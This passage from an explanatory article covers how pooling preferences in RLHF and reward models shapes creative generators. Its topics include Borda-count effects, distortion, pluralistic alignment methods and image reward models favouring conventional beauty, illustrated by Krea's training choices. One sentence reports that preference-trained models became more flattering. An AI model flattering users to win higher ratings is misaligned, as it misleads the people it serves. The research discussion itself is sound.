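Other developers may not know how much personalization could improve their models. A commenter on an online forum described asking the developer of a major new image generator how much of its expensive rating data reflected individual raters' tastes. The developer had no idea and seemed never to have considered the question. This is a second-hand account of one conversation, but it is consistent with how some public datasets record their labels. HPSv2's training set, for example, has a single labeller per group.

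In HPSv2's test set, several people judged the same images and agreed 78.1% of the time, which means that a shared ranking could match an individual rater at most 87% of the time. That leaves less room for personalization than in LiteraryTaste, but the written guidelines and the uneven quality of the images probably raised agreement. Users choosing freely between well-made pictures would probably agree less.

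### What personal models cost

Few people will make enough choices to train a good personal model. Choosing an image can take seconds, but LiteraryTaste's readers needed two to five hours for 100 pairs of passages and a survey. At that rate, the 200 ratings Midjourney recommends would take four to ten hours for passages and longer for whole stories. Chung and colleagues tell developers that 15 choices can be enough for a decent model, but that advice relies on the inflated accuracy figures.

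Chen and colleagues show that a short history of someone's choices reveals little about that person's preferences. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length. But when the researchers estimated each person's weights for these features separately from two halves of that person's conversations, usually about three in each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. A developer can reduce the problem by starting from a pooled model and letting each person's choices adjust it only slightly, so that the result stays close to the pooled model for people who have made few choices.

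Personal models also require a company to keep a record of what each person likes. Choices between passages about illness, sex or religion might reveal things that a reader would not put in a survey. Midjourney has invited users to answer surveys about their age, gender, country and personality to study how these relate to taste. It says that the data are private and that users can skip questions and request deletion. Kirk and colleagues' participants gave methods that asked for their preferences an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that inferred them. Psychological traits and bodily responses were among the least acceptable sources.

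A profile can also narrow what a person sees. Nijijourney's *introducing personalization*, a guide to Midjourney's anime model, warns that someone who rates only pictures of women will get a style that cannot draw men well. It tells users to judge each picture against others of its kind, even if they dislike that kind. With fiction, a model trained on a reader's taste for suspense might stop offering quiet stories, and the reader could then no longer correct the model by choosing one.

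Training on what people choose in the moment can reward qualities that do them little good. Kirk and colleagues found that their preference-trained models were more flattering and acted more like a friend than the others, and that people rated conversations with these traits higher. The pooled model learned from the same kind of ratings, so personalization alone did not cause these traits. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could use predictions of what keeps each player engaged to make games addictive, and their licence for the *Rushes* data prohibits malicious use.

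Midjourney's users can partly control the narrowing by keeping several profiles for different projects, turning down a profile's strength or leaving it out of a prompt.

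## How the rule for pooling judgments picks the winner

Standard preference training combines everyone's choices into a single score for each work. When readers disagree, as the readers Chung and colleagues recruited did on most pairs, the winner depends on both their tastes and the pooling rule. An invented example with four stories shows how.

### Four stories and two groups of readers

Half the readers are in group one and half are in group two. The table shows how much each group enjoys each story, on a scale from 0 to 10.

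| Story | Group one | Group two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two equally large groups of readers compare stories in pairs, and each reader always chooses the story they enjoy more. Group one ranks the stories A, C, D, B, and group two ranks them B, C, D, A. A and B therefore each win half of their comparisons against any other story. C also wins half of its comparisons against A and B, but it wins all of them against D.

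If readers see all six pairs equally often, C wins two thirds of its comparisons, A and B each win half, and D wins a third. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives scores of about +0.53 for C, 0 for A and B, and −0.53 for D. C gets the top score even though nobody ranks it first and readers enjoy it less on average than A or B.

The scores also fit the choices badly. They imply that 74% of readers prefer C to D, when all of them do, and that 63% prefer C to A, when half do. No set of single scores can match all the choices, because A would have to score the same as both C and D while C scored far above D.

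Training can turn this modest lead into almost complete dominance. Suppose a generator starts equally likely to write any of the four stories, and a developer applies RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1. The best generator under that objective writes C about 99% of the time, up from 25%.

### Bradley–Terry training as a Borda count

The outcome is the same as under a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. With four candidates, each voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. C gets 2 points from every reader. A gets 3 points from half the readers and none from the others, for an average of 1.5. Dividing each average by three, the number of rivals, gives the win rates above.

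Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training on choices from mixed groups ranks works by their Borda count. This holds when the data contain unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally likely to appear, and the model can give each work any score.

The proof starts from the point where training stops, when no small change to any score would lower the loss. For each story Y, this happens when the wins the model predicts add up to the wins the story actually had:

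sum over rivals Z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_Y − r_Z))) = sum over rivals Z of the share of readers who prefer Y to Z

For C, the left side is 0.63 + 0.63 + 0.74 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, so both equal 2. If we also count every story as tying with itself, each side increases by a half. Every story is then compared with the same four scores, so the left side depends only on the story's own score and rises with it. A story with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

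Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also give a version of the result for works that appear in comparisons at different rates. In that version, a work's Borda count is its chance of beating a rival drawn at those rates.

Real reward models don't meet the last condition, because they calculate scores from features that many works share. Changing one feature's weight to fit some comparisons also changes the scores of other works. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a model rank one work above another that every rater prefers. In the four-story case, the model might rank D above C.

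Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average enjoyment if individual tastes act like random noise around each work's average, with the same spread for every work. The four stories do not meet this condition, because opinions of A and B differ by 10 points while opinions of C and D do not differ. Opinions of an experimental story could easily vary more than opinions of a conventional one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of Borda is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

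Borda also gives raters a reason to lie. If group one's readers falsely chose D over C, all four stories would tie, and a winner picked at random would be worth 4.25 to them on average, slightly more than C. But if they also chose B over C, B, the story they like least, would win. Most paid raters have no stake in the outcome, but a community that knew its votes would shape a model might misreport its preferences.

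### Which pairs readers see

C leads only because D is included. Without D, the other three stories each win half of their comparisons and tie, even though no reader has changed their opinion of A, B or C.

Including a weak story can also change the winner. If group one has 60% of the readers, A wins 60% of its comparisons, but C still wins two thirds because its extra wins against B offset its extra losses to A. Without the weak story, D, C's win rate falls to 50% and A comes first. With D included, A overtakes C only if group one has more than two thirds of the readers.

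Adding a near-copy of D helps C further. With equal groups again, C wins three quarters of its comparisons and its fitted score rises from 0.53 to about 0.90. Near-copies are common because a language model often produces several versions of the same idea. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to works with many close neighbours, so that D and its copy together count for about as much as D did alone. But the developer has to decide what makes two works close. Two stories with the same twist but different characters might count as copies or as separate ideas.

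Weak competitors are common in image data such as HPSv3's, which includes failed images from early generators. If everyone prefers a pleasant landscape to the failed images, but some people prefer the failed images to a strange woodcut, including them raises the landscape's score relative to the woodcut's.

Rankings of AI systems have the same weakness. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that Chatbot Arena, later called LM Arena, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and showed new and highly ranked chatbots more often. Its ranking could therefore depend on how the site paired chatbots. Similarly, in the SemEval humour competition, a system whose jokes everyone found mildly funny could have beaten one that half the voters loved.

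### Distortion

Readers get an average of 4 from C and could have had 5 from A or B. Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between such figures distortion:

distortion = best average value that one generator could give everyone / average value that the trained generator gives

Here it is 5/4, or 1.25. A distortion of 1 would mean that pooling had lost nothing.

The loss arises because a choice records which story a reader preferred but not by how much. If C were worth 9 to everyone, the choices would be the same, but C would be the best story on average. If C were worth only 0.2 and D 0.1, the choices would again be the same, but picking C would mean a distortion of 25. No pooling rule can distinguish these cases using only the choices.

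Less consistent readers reveal more. Someone who enjoys A slightly more than C will sometimes choose C, but someone who enjoys A far more almost never will, so the frequency of each choice carries some information about the size of the difference. Gölz and colleagues represent this with a separate Bradley–Terry formula for each reader. Values run from 0 to 1, and b measures how reliably choices follow them:

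P(reader chooses X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (value of X − value of Y)))

When b is small, this curve is nearly a straight line, so averaging many readers' choices comes close to averaging their values. When b is large, the curve flattens at both ends, and a strong preference produces almost the same choices as a moderate one.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

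(b / 2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

For Borda, and so for RLHF without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this figure.

| b | Chance of choosing a work worth 1 over a work worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case may be below this limit, but for large b it is at least about b, twice the best possible guarantee. The loss on real data may be much smaller than in these worst cases. In the example that sets the best possible guarantee, a small minority loves one story, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so the data don't show which story the minority loves.

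Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses the comparisons directly instead of scoring each work, and looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the four-story case, any mixture of A, B and C qualifies, and only D is ruled out. Removing D changes nothing, so including D doesn't help C. But if group one has even a small majority, A beats every other story, and the generator writes only A.

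The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can make RLHF's losses much larger. Suppose readers mostly compare a generator's two drafts, X and Y, with a famous author's passage, and seldom with each other. When the readers' tastes differ, one set of scores cannot fit every comparison, so training fits the common comparisons and may score X and Y in the wrong order. That order matters because the penalty keeps the generator close to a starting model that hardly ever produces the famous passage, so its output is nearly always X or Y. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can grow exponentially with b in such cases.

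Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the works people compared and the works the generator tends to produce. When both come from the same model, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second refines the first more than it rebuts it. This result supports collecting judgments on the generator's own drafts. LitBench's labels come from comparisons of stories written by forum users, which may differ a good deal from what a language model writes.

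### Other rules applied to the same stories

The table shows what other methods would do with the four stories and two equal groups.

| Method | Story chosen | Value to group one | Value to group two | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | C | 4 | 4 | Choices only |
| Majority label for each pair | C | 4 | 4 | Several raters for each pair |
| Worst-off group, using values | A or B at random | 5 on average | 5 on average | Each group's enjoyment |
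| Worst-off group, using choices | C | 4 | 4 | Who made each choice; how many groups exist |
| Jury with equal seats | A or B (tie) | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | Raters' characteristics and ratings |
| Low end of the spread | C | 4 | 4 | Choices only |
| Separate models | Each group's favourite | 10 | 10 | The group of every rater and user |

**Majority labels.** Many developers have several people judge each pair and train on the majority's answer. With equal groups, C against D is the only pair with a majority, so C comes first if ties count as half a win. If one more reader joins group one, the majority label for every pair matches that group's ranking of A first, then C, D and B. B comes last, although almost half the readers prefer it to every other story. Ordinary pooling keeps the minority's choices, so B would still score about the same as A.

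Halpern and colleagues equate this method with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. The method makes sense if disagreement comes from careless mistakes, because the majority is then more likely to be right than a single rater. It can be used without knowing who the raters are, but it requires several judgments per label and discards the size of each majority.

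**The worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains the generator to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. If the generator always writes A, group two gets 0, and if it always writes C, both groups get 4. Writing A half the time and B half the time gives each group an average of 5, which is the best result under this rule.

The method first has to find the groups. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires a record of who made each choice, which forum votes usually lack. The developer also has to choose the number of groups.

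Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices by mixing two simulated groups in different proportions. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. RLHF trained on the ten-to-one data produced answers that beat the starting model's answers 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, these rates were 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority.

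GPT-4 simulated the raters in these tests and also judged the final answers. The researchers had given the two groups of simulated users different preferences, and the method placed every user in the correct group within four rounds. Real readers would be harder to sort, since most readers in LiteraryTaste had fairly mild preferences.

A bigger problem in the four-story example is that the reward models are trained only on which stories readers choose, not on how much they enjoy them. Group one's reward model would place A as far above the middle of its scale as B is below it, so an even mixture of the two would score exactly in the middle. C would score above the middle for both groups, so the method would write C, even though alternating between A and B would give every reader more enjoyment on average. Alternating can also lower average enjoyment when one group is tiny. If group one had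 99% of the readers, always writing A would average 9.9, while alternating would average 5.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide whose judgment counts by allotting seats on a jury to people with chosen characteristics, such as six from one group and six from another. A model trained on each rater's past labels predicts how that person would judge a new example. The program fills the seats many times with different raters who fit the description, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and reports the median of those averages.

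A jury with six seats for each group would give A and B 5 each, C 4 and D 3, so A and B would tie. With eight seats for group one and four for group two, A would win with 6.7 to B's 3.3. Allotting seats makes explicit how much each group's taste counts, but someone still has to decide the split.

In the experiment with imitated authors, the pooled judgments narrowly favoured the prompted chatbots' passages because lay readers far outnumbered MFA writers. If the two groups had equal weight, the same judgments would favour the human writers, with the AI's passage chosen only about 42% of the time.

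A jury needs several labels from each rater, and information about rater characteristics that are related to taste. Allotting seats by age would not help if both age groups contained the same mix of people who love A and people who love B. In the art and photograph ratings described earlier, age, gender and education predicted a new rater's scores poorly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the jury idea to reward models. Its method learns a few shared reward functions and describes each rater as a mixture of them, so that raters with similar tastes can share data.

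**The spread of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each work a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ:

P(X preferred to Y) = Φ( (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given number. This model can match the choices among the four stories that single scores could not. If A and B are both at 0 with a width of 10, and C and D are at 0.1 and −0.1 with a width of 0.05 each, the formula predicts that 99.8% of readers prefer C to D and 50.4% prefer C to A.

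The wide curves show that readers are divided over A and B, even with no record of who the readers were. But they do not show whether the same people love both stories or different people love each. They also do not show that A averages 5 and C averages 4, because the choices did not contain that information.

A developer who picks the work with the best low-end score will choose C, which nobody hates. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this cautious approach on chatbot answers, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that ranked answers by the first percentile of their spread of scores did so on 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

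That caution makes more sense for safety than for fiction. A developer of a story generator might prefer to use the high end of the spread, which favours A and B, but the researchers did not test this. The training data must also preserve the disagreement, and HPSv3's pooled labels do not.

### Finding the groups and serving them separately

Giving each group its own model is the only method in the table that gives everyone their favourite. It also does not require knowing how much anyone enjoyed a story, since a group's favourite can be identified from its choices alone. But the developer has to know which group each reader belongs to, both in training and when someone asks for a story.

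Single, anonymous comparisons cannot show whether readers fall into groups with different tastes. In the example, if each reader judges one pair, half choose A over C and half choose C over A, but the data would look the same if every reader tossed a coin. Two comparisons from the same person can reveal the difference. Readers in the example who choose A over C also choose A over D, and those who choose C over A also choose D over A. Their two answers about A therefore always match, while coin-tossers' answers would match only half the time.

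Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of rater in a population and their proportions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people to choose among three options, which also links several judgments by one person. Some existing datasets contain such links, such as HPSv2 with its rankings of four images, but ordinary training splits each ranking into separate pairs and ignores that one person made them all.

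When a service knows something about its users, one comparison from each may be enough. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single system whose output depends on the user's groups, which the developer defines in advance. The groups can overlap, so a reader might count as both a thriller fan and a poetry reader. Their method keeps a set of output probabilities for each group, combines the sets for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's comparison. This avoids training a separate model for every combination of groups, which would quickly become impractical because ten yes-or-no groups have up to 1,024 combinations.

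With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite, its distortion can approach 1. However, small groups need a larger total sample, and grouping helps only if it is related to taste. Dividing the readers of the four stories by month of birth, for example, would put equal numbers of A's and B's fans into each group.

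Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one choice per person for training, then measured how much people would enjoy the results. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, which means the group received about 93% of the value of its best single option. Under Nash learning without groups, distortion averaged 1.28, or about 78% of that value.

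The evidence from creative work is less encouraging, since the best personal method that Xu and colleagues tried on interactive stories barely beat guessing the most popular option. Coffee drinkers may divide into clearer groups than readers do, or the stories' players may have made too few choices to show their taste. A company can avoid the problem by training on one group's taste alone, which in the example gives that group 10 and the other group 0.

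### When simple pooling is good enough

Pooling everyone's choices is cheap because it needs only one comparison per person and no information about who they are. Collecting repeated judgments from the same people leaves less money for judgments of new works, and a reward model trained on few works may make worse mistakes than one that ignores differences in taste.

When readers mostly agree, the choice of rule matters little. If 90% of the readers belong to group one, A wins 90% of its comparisons and comes first under pooled Bradley–Terry training, majority labels and Nash learning. A also has the highest average value, at 9. The HPSv2 raters agreed with each other more than the readers in LiteraryTaste did. Halpern and colleagues note that pooling has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

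A Borda count gives a reader who adores A no more influence than one who slightly prefers it, which can be an advantage too. A rule that maximised average enjoyment would let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, especially if they could exaggerate on a rating scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

C can still be a reasonable choice for a single winner. A magazine that can print only one caption has to disappoint someone, and C gives every reader at least 4 points of enjoyment, while A gives half of them none. The case for compromise is weaker for a generator, which usually writes for one person at a time. If that person's group is known, writing C gives them 6 fewer points than the caption their group prefers and benefits nobody else.

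## Image generators trained on broad and on narrow taste

An image generator trained on many people's pooled choices learns to make pictures that most of them like. This is a problem when a user wants a picture that most people would not like, such as a blurred, gloomy street for the cover of a crime novel. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generators and reward models follow such requests or fall back on conventional beauty. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, argues that developers should not pool aesthetic tastes, and has built generators on that principle.

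### Three hundred requests for bad pictures

Guo and colleagues started from 300 captions of everyday photographs. They took their definition of a bad picture from VisionReward, a dataset with written guidelines for rating separate qualities of an image, such as clarity, lighting, colour and emotion. For each caption, they chose two to four qualities at random and gave a large Qwen model the guidelines' descriptions of a bad rating for those qualities. They used the model to rewrite the caption as a prompt for a picture with those faults. One resulting prompt describes a pizza that is blurry, noisy and flat.

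Ten generators each made two pictures per caption, one from the plain version and one from the rewritten version. Qwen then picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt, or marked a tie. A generator succeeded if Qwen picked the picture made from the rewritten prompt, which was meant to have the faults.

To check Qwen's decisions, 18 people labelled 40 examples between them. Leaving out ties, Qwen agreed with their average answer 92% of the time. The check excluded images that might upset people, although the study is partly about gloomy or disturbing images. Qwen also wrote the prompts it later judged, but this should matter little when comparing the ten generators, since it affects them all alike.

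### How reward models score the faults

Guo and colleagues gave each reward model the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and counted how often it scored the picture Qwen had chosen higher, excluding ties. For comparison, they also tested CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a text and were not trained on preferences.

| Scorer | Training data | Agreement with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
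| BLIP | Images and texts, no preferences | 96.5% |
| CLIP | Images and texts, no preferences | 91.3% |
| PickScore | App users' choices | 85.1% |
| HPS | Discord users' choices | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Another preference dataset | 76.2% |
| MPS | Another preference dataset | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Mainly paid raters' choices | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mainly paid raters' choices | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, so it usually preferred the prettier picture even when the prompt asked for the other one. The much simpler BLIP almost always chose correctly, so the prompts were not too complicated to understand.

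PickScore and HPS agreed with Qwen about as often as GPT-5 did (85.3%), so the researchers' conclusion that reward models in general do very poorly on this test is too harsh on those two. GPT-5's score was lower than it might have been, however, because the researchers counted its ties as votes for the plain picture. PickScore and HPS learned from people judging pictures they had asked for themselves, whereas HPSv2's labellers were told to put beauty before fit to the prompt, and a reward model trained on their choices would be expected to do the same. The models also differ in size and in the images they learned from, so the instructions may not be the whole explanation.

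The published figures imply that the faulty picture was the right answer in nearly every pair. A scorer that gave blurrier pictures higher scores would therefore have done very well, whatever the prompt. The test is a good measure of bias towards polished pictures but a poor measure of how well a model interprets prompts.

### *The Scream* and the angry face

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), a poster by Guo and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML, reports scores from the reward model HPSv3, which typically run from 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, while pictures that Google's Nano Banana generator made from plain captions averaged 12.1. Three works from the LAPIS collection scored below zero. The researchers also scored about 10,000 LAPIS artworks, and some reward models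 rated them lower than the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

These scores cannot be compared with each other, because each belongs to a different prompt and Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. They therefore do not show that HPSv3 would give a higher score to a prettier version of the figure on Munch's bridge.

Guo and colleagues reply that low scores will train generators to avoid such styles, whatever the reason for the scores. But with a method such as GRPO, a generator learns to avoid Munch's style only if a smoother version of the same scene scores higher. The test with 300 captions is better evidence that this would happen, because both pictures in each pair had the same prompt.

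The researchers also tested emotion separately. They used Nano Banana to generate a happy face and then edit it to look sad, angry or afraid, changing as little else as possible. They then gave the reward models a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

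The figures show how often each model scored the correct face above the happy one. In one example, the prompt asked for a negative emotion, but HPSv3 gave the happy face 14.6 and the angry one 11.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that 3.2-point gap implies that about 96% of raters would choose the happy face.

The happy face was always the original and the others were always edits, so any damage from editing would also have lowered the scores of the negative faces. Such damage can't explain most of the result, since HPSv2 scored the same kind of edits and did much better than HPSv3.

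### DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea

A biased reward model matters most when a developer uses it for training. Two relatives of Flux Dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, show the possible effects. ByteDance made one, which Guo and colleagues call DanceFlux, by training Flux Dev further with a form of GRPO that rewarded high HPSv2.1 scores and also used CLIP to reward pictures that matched the prompt. Krea made the other, FLUX.1 Krea, by taking a rawer version of the model than Flux Dev and training it towards its own team's taste.

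The table shows each generator's average HPSv3 score for pictures made from the plain captions and from the rewritten ones. Every picture was scored against the plain caption, so the scores measure how conventionally attractive the pictures are. A large drop from the plain to the rewritten captions means that the generator produced the faults.

| Generator | Further training | Plain prompt | Faults requested | Success |
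|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | General aesthetic reward | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| Flux Dev | Starting point for DanceFlux | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 60% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| SDXL | Starting point for Playground | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground | Aesthetics | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
| SD3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
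| SD3.5 with GenEval | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72% |
| SD3.5 with PickScore | PickScore reward | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
| Nano Banana | Not disclosed | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

DanceFlux hardly responded to requests for pictures with faults. Its score fell by only 1.1 points, and in 64% of cases the picture meant to have the faults fitted the request no better than the ordinary one. FLUX.1 Krea's score fell by 4.4 points, and it succeeded more than twice as often as DanceFlux.

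DanceFlux also had trouble drawing negative emotions. When a prompt mentioned an angry, frightened or sad face only once, the model usually drew a neutral or cheerful one, but it could draw happy faces on request.

To test whether DanceFlux only lacked a suitable starting point, Guo and colleagues gave both generators a faulty picture that Nano Banana had made, along with its prompt. Both cleaned it up. DanceFlux raised the picture's HPSv3 score by 3.1 points and FLUX.1 Krea raised it by 2.2, so FLUX.1 Krea, which was trained on narrower taste, also drifted towards conventional beauty.

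The researchers then wrote prompts for social criticism, on subjects such as war, pollution and inequality. For an anti-war prompt, DanceFlux produced a clean picture with a warm, almost happy feeling, while FLUX.1 Krea's picture kept the horror. HPSv3 gave DanceFlux's picture the higher score in all 20 pairs reported on the poster. Guo and colleagues call this a form of censorship, a term they extend to any narrowing of expression through optimisation, intended or not. They chose not to measure how critical a picture is, because that is subjective, and published the pictures so that readers could judge. Playground complicates their account, because it had also been trained for aesthetics but kept the critical content.

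### What the comparison can show about taste

FLUX.1 Krea's success rate is 42 percentage points higher than DanceFlux's, but only part of that gap can be attributed to the aesthetic reward. DanceFlux started from Flux Dev, so the fall from 56% to 36% is a fairly clean measure of the effect of ByteDance's training. The remaining 22 points separate Flux Dev from FLUX.1 Krea, and could come from Krea's rawer starting model, hand-picked training images, lighter training or narrower preference data. Guo and colleagues suggest the starting model as a likely reason.

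To isolate the effect of narrow taste, researchers would have to train two copies of the same raw model, one on a crowd's choices and the other on a small team's, using the same method and the same number of choices. The existing comparison shows that a general aesthetic reward can make a generator produce images that don't match the request, but it doesn't show that a narrow reward avoids this problem.

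A general reward doesn't always do so much harm either. Training SD3.5 with PickScore lowered its success rate by only two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Its faulty pictures still became much prettier, and their average HPSv3 score rose from 6.5 to 10.7. Qwen's scoring treated even a slight advantage as a success, so a slightly blurred picture could pass while keeping most of its polish.

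FLUX.1 Krea's advantage also seems limited to style. One user who ran it on a set of complicated prompts soon after its release found that it followed them no better than Flux Dev did.

### Krea's case against pooling aesthetic tastes

When Krea released FLUX.1 Krea in July 2025, it said it wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and excessive brightness. It traced part of this look to the pictures that generators learn from. Developers often use a scoring model called LAION Aesthetics to pick attractive training images, and Krea found that it strongly favoured pictures of women, soft textures, blurred backgrounds and bright images. A generator trained on the filtered pictures will tend to produce the same things even before raters compare its outputs.

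Fifty volunteers supplied most of the ratings in one collection behind this scoring model, so a "general" aesthetic score can itself reflect a rather narrow taste. Krea's objection to the filter is therefore separate from its objection to pooling.

The argument about pooling concerns the later stage, when people choose between pictures. Krea agreed that large and varied data help with qualities that have a right answer, such as legible text and correct anatomy, but considered mixing tastes almost harmful for aesthetics. It gave the example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A generator could learn to please either user, but one trained on both users' choices leans too weakly towards each taste to satisfy anyone. This resembles the compromise story that won the pooled vote in the earlier example, though Krea offered it as an illustration,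 not a measurement.

Krea instead trained on a small collection that reflected one aesthetic. Weights & Biases' summary of the release, *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, reports that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger collections of mixed quality. Public preference datasets had introduced a bias towards symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions.

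In an online discussion, Krea's lead researcher said that plastic-looking skin had been the most common complaint about Flux, so the team concentrated on photorealism. They first tried rewarding pictures that a classifier could not recognise as AI-made, with little success. Training directly on good photographs was more reliable. The researcher also described a trade-off between stability and variety. A developer can easily get perfect anatomy by letting the model collapse into a few kinds of picture, but the results are boring.

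The fashion and drawing example is most convincing for short prompts that don't name a style. A prompt like "a minimalist drawing of a cat" already specifies which taste to follow. One participant in the same discussion argued that a person who types "a cat reading a book" wants a realistic cat, and that anyone who wants a drawing can say so. This rule is sensible as long as the generator follows the prompt, which DanceFlux often failed to do.

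Black Forest Labs helped to develop the model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* promotes it as "opinionated" and says that people rated it about as highly as FLUX1.1 [pro], one of the company's closed models, but gives no details of the assessments. Guo and colleagues similarly report that HPSv3 gave nearly the same score to ordinary pictures from FLUX.1 Krea (12.1) and Flux Dev (12.2). Krea's narrower taste does not seem to have made its pictures unpopular. But the similar ratings also weaken the claim that the team's taste differs much from the public's, at least for everyday subjects.

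### How Krea trained its next model

Krea built its next generator, Krea 2, from scratch. Lee, Millon and colleagues describe the training in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which Krea published in June 2026. Taste influences the training at several stages, and Krea handles it differently at each.

For the first and largest stage of training, Lee and colleagues did not select images by aesthetic score, because doing so may discard a photograph that was blurred on purpose. They argue that even a bad picture is useful if its caption describes it accurately, since the generator can then learn what to avoid. They removed duplicates, pictures that a language model could not describe well, and AI-made images, which they found biased the output even in small amounts. When training at higher resolutions, they used aesthetic filters only to remove the worst pictures. These choices keep the generator able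 to produce unusual styles.

The team then fine-tuned the model on a small set of highly attractive images that staff had chosen by hand. This reduced oversaturated colours and odd textures. It was also the first stage at which the staff's taste strongly affected the model, through choices that no outsider voted on.

Krea trained on preference pairs with its own variant of DPO, first using many synthetic pairs and then only human choices. The raters all worked in house and knew the model's strengths and quirks. Such people may recognise a recurring effect, such as a certain kind of glow, that a newcomer would like on first sight. DPO lowered the probability of both outputs in a pair, as Lambert describes for text. The model drifted away from its original training and began to produce fine-grained flaws, so Krea added a term to the loss to limit the drift.

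The last main stage of training was reinforcement learning with four rewards. The most influential was a Bradley–Terry model of general aesthetics. Lee and colleagues also tried a model that compares two pictures and picks one, but the Bradley–Terry model offered a better balance of speed and quality. The other rewards covered legible text, structural errors and fidelity to the prompt. For fidelity, Krea breaks each prompt into requirements that a judge can check one by one. The structural reward was needed because the generator had learned to make pictures that looked good at first glance but had extra fingers or distorted limbs.

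Separate rewards let a developer treat taste differently from correctness. Almost anyone can spot a sixth finger, so a large crowd can judge such errors without mixing aesthetic tastes. The developer still has to decide how to weigh beauty against fidelity, and the report gives no weights.

Krea still pools its in-house raters' tastes, because its aesthetic reward, like HPSv2, gives each picture a single score. Lee and colleagues do not report how many raters there were or how often they agreed.

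### Why Krea kept a reward for variety

Krea 2 was trained on long captions, but most users type only a few words. A separate language model, the prompt expander, therefore turns a short request into a detailed description before the image model runs. For "an old man returning a library book", it might add rain, a tired librarian and the grain of old film, all aesthetic choices that the user left open.

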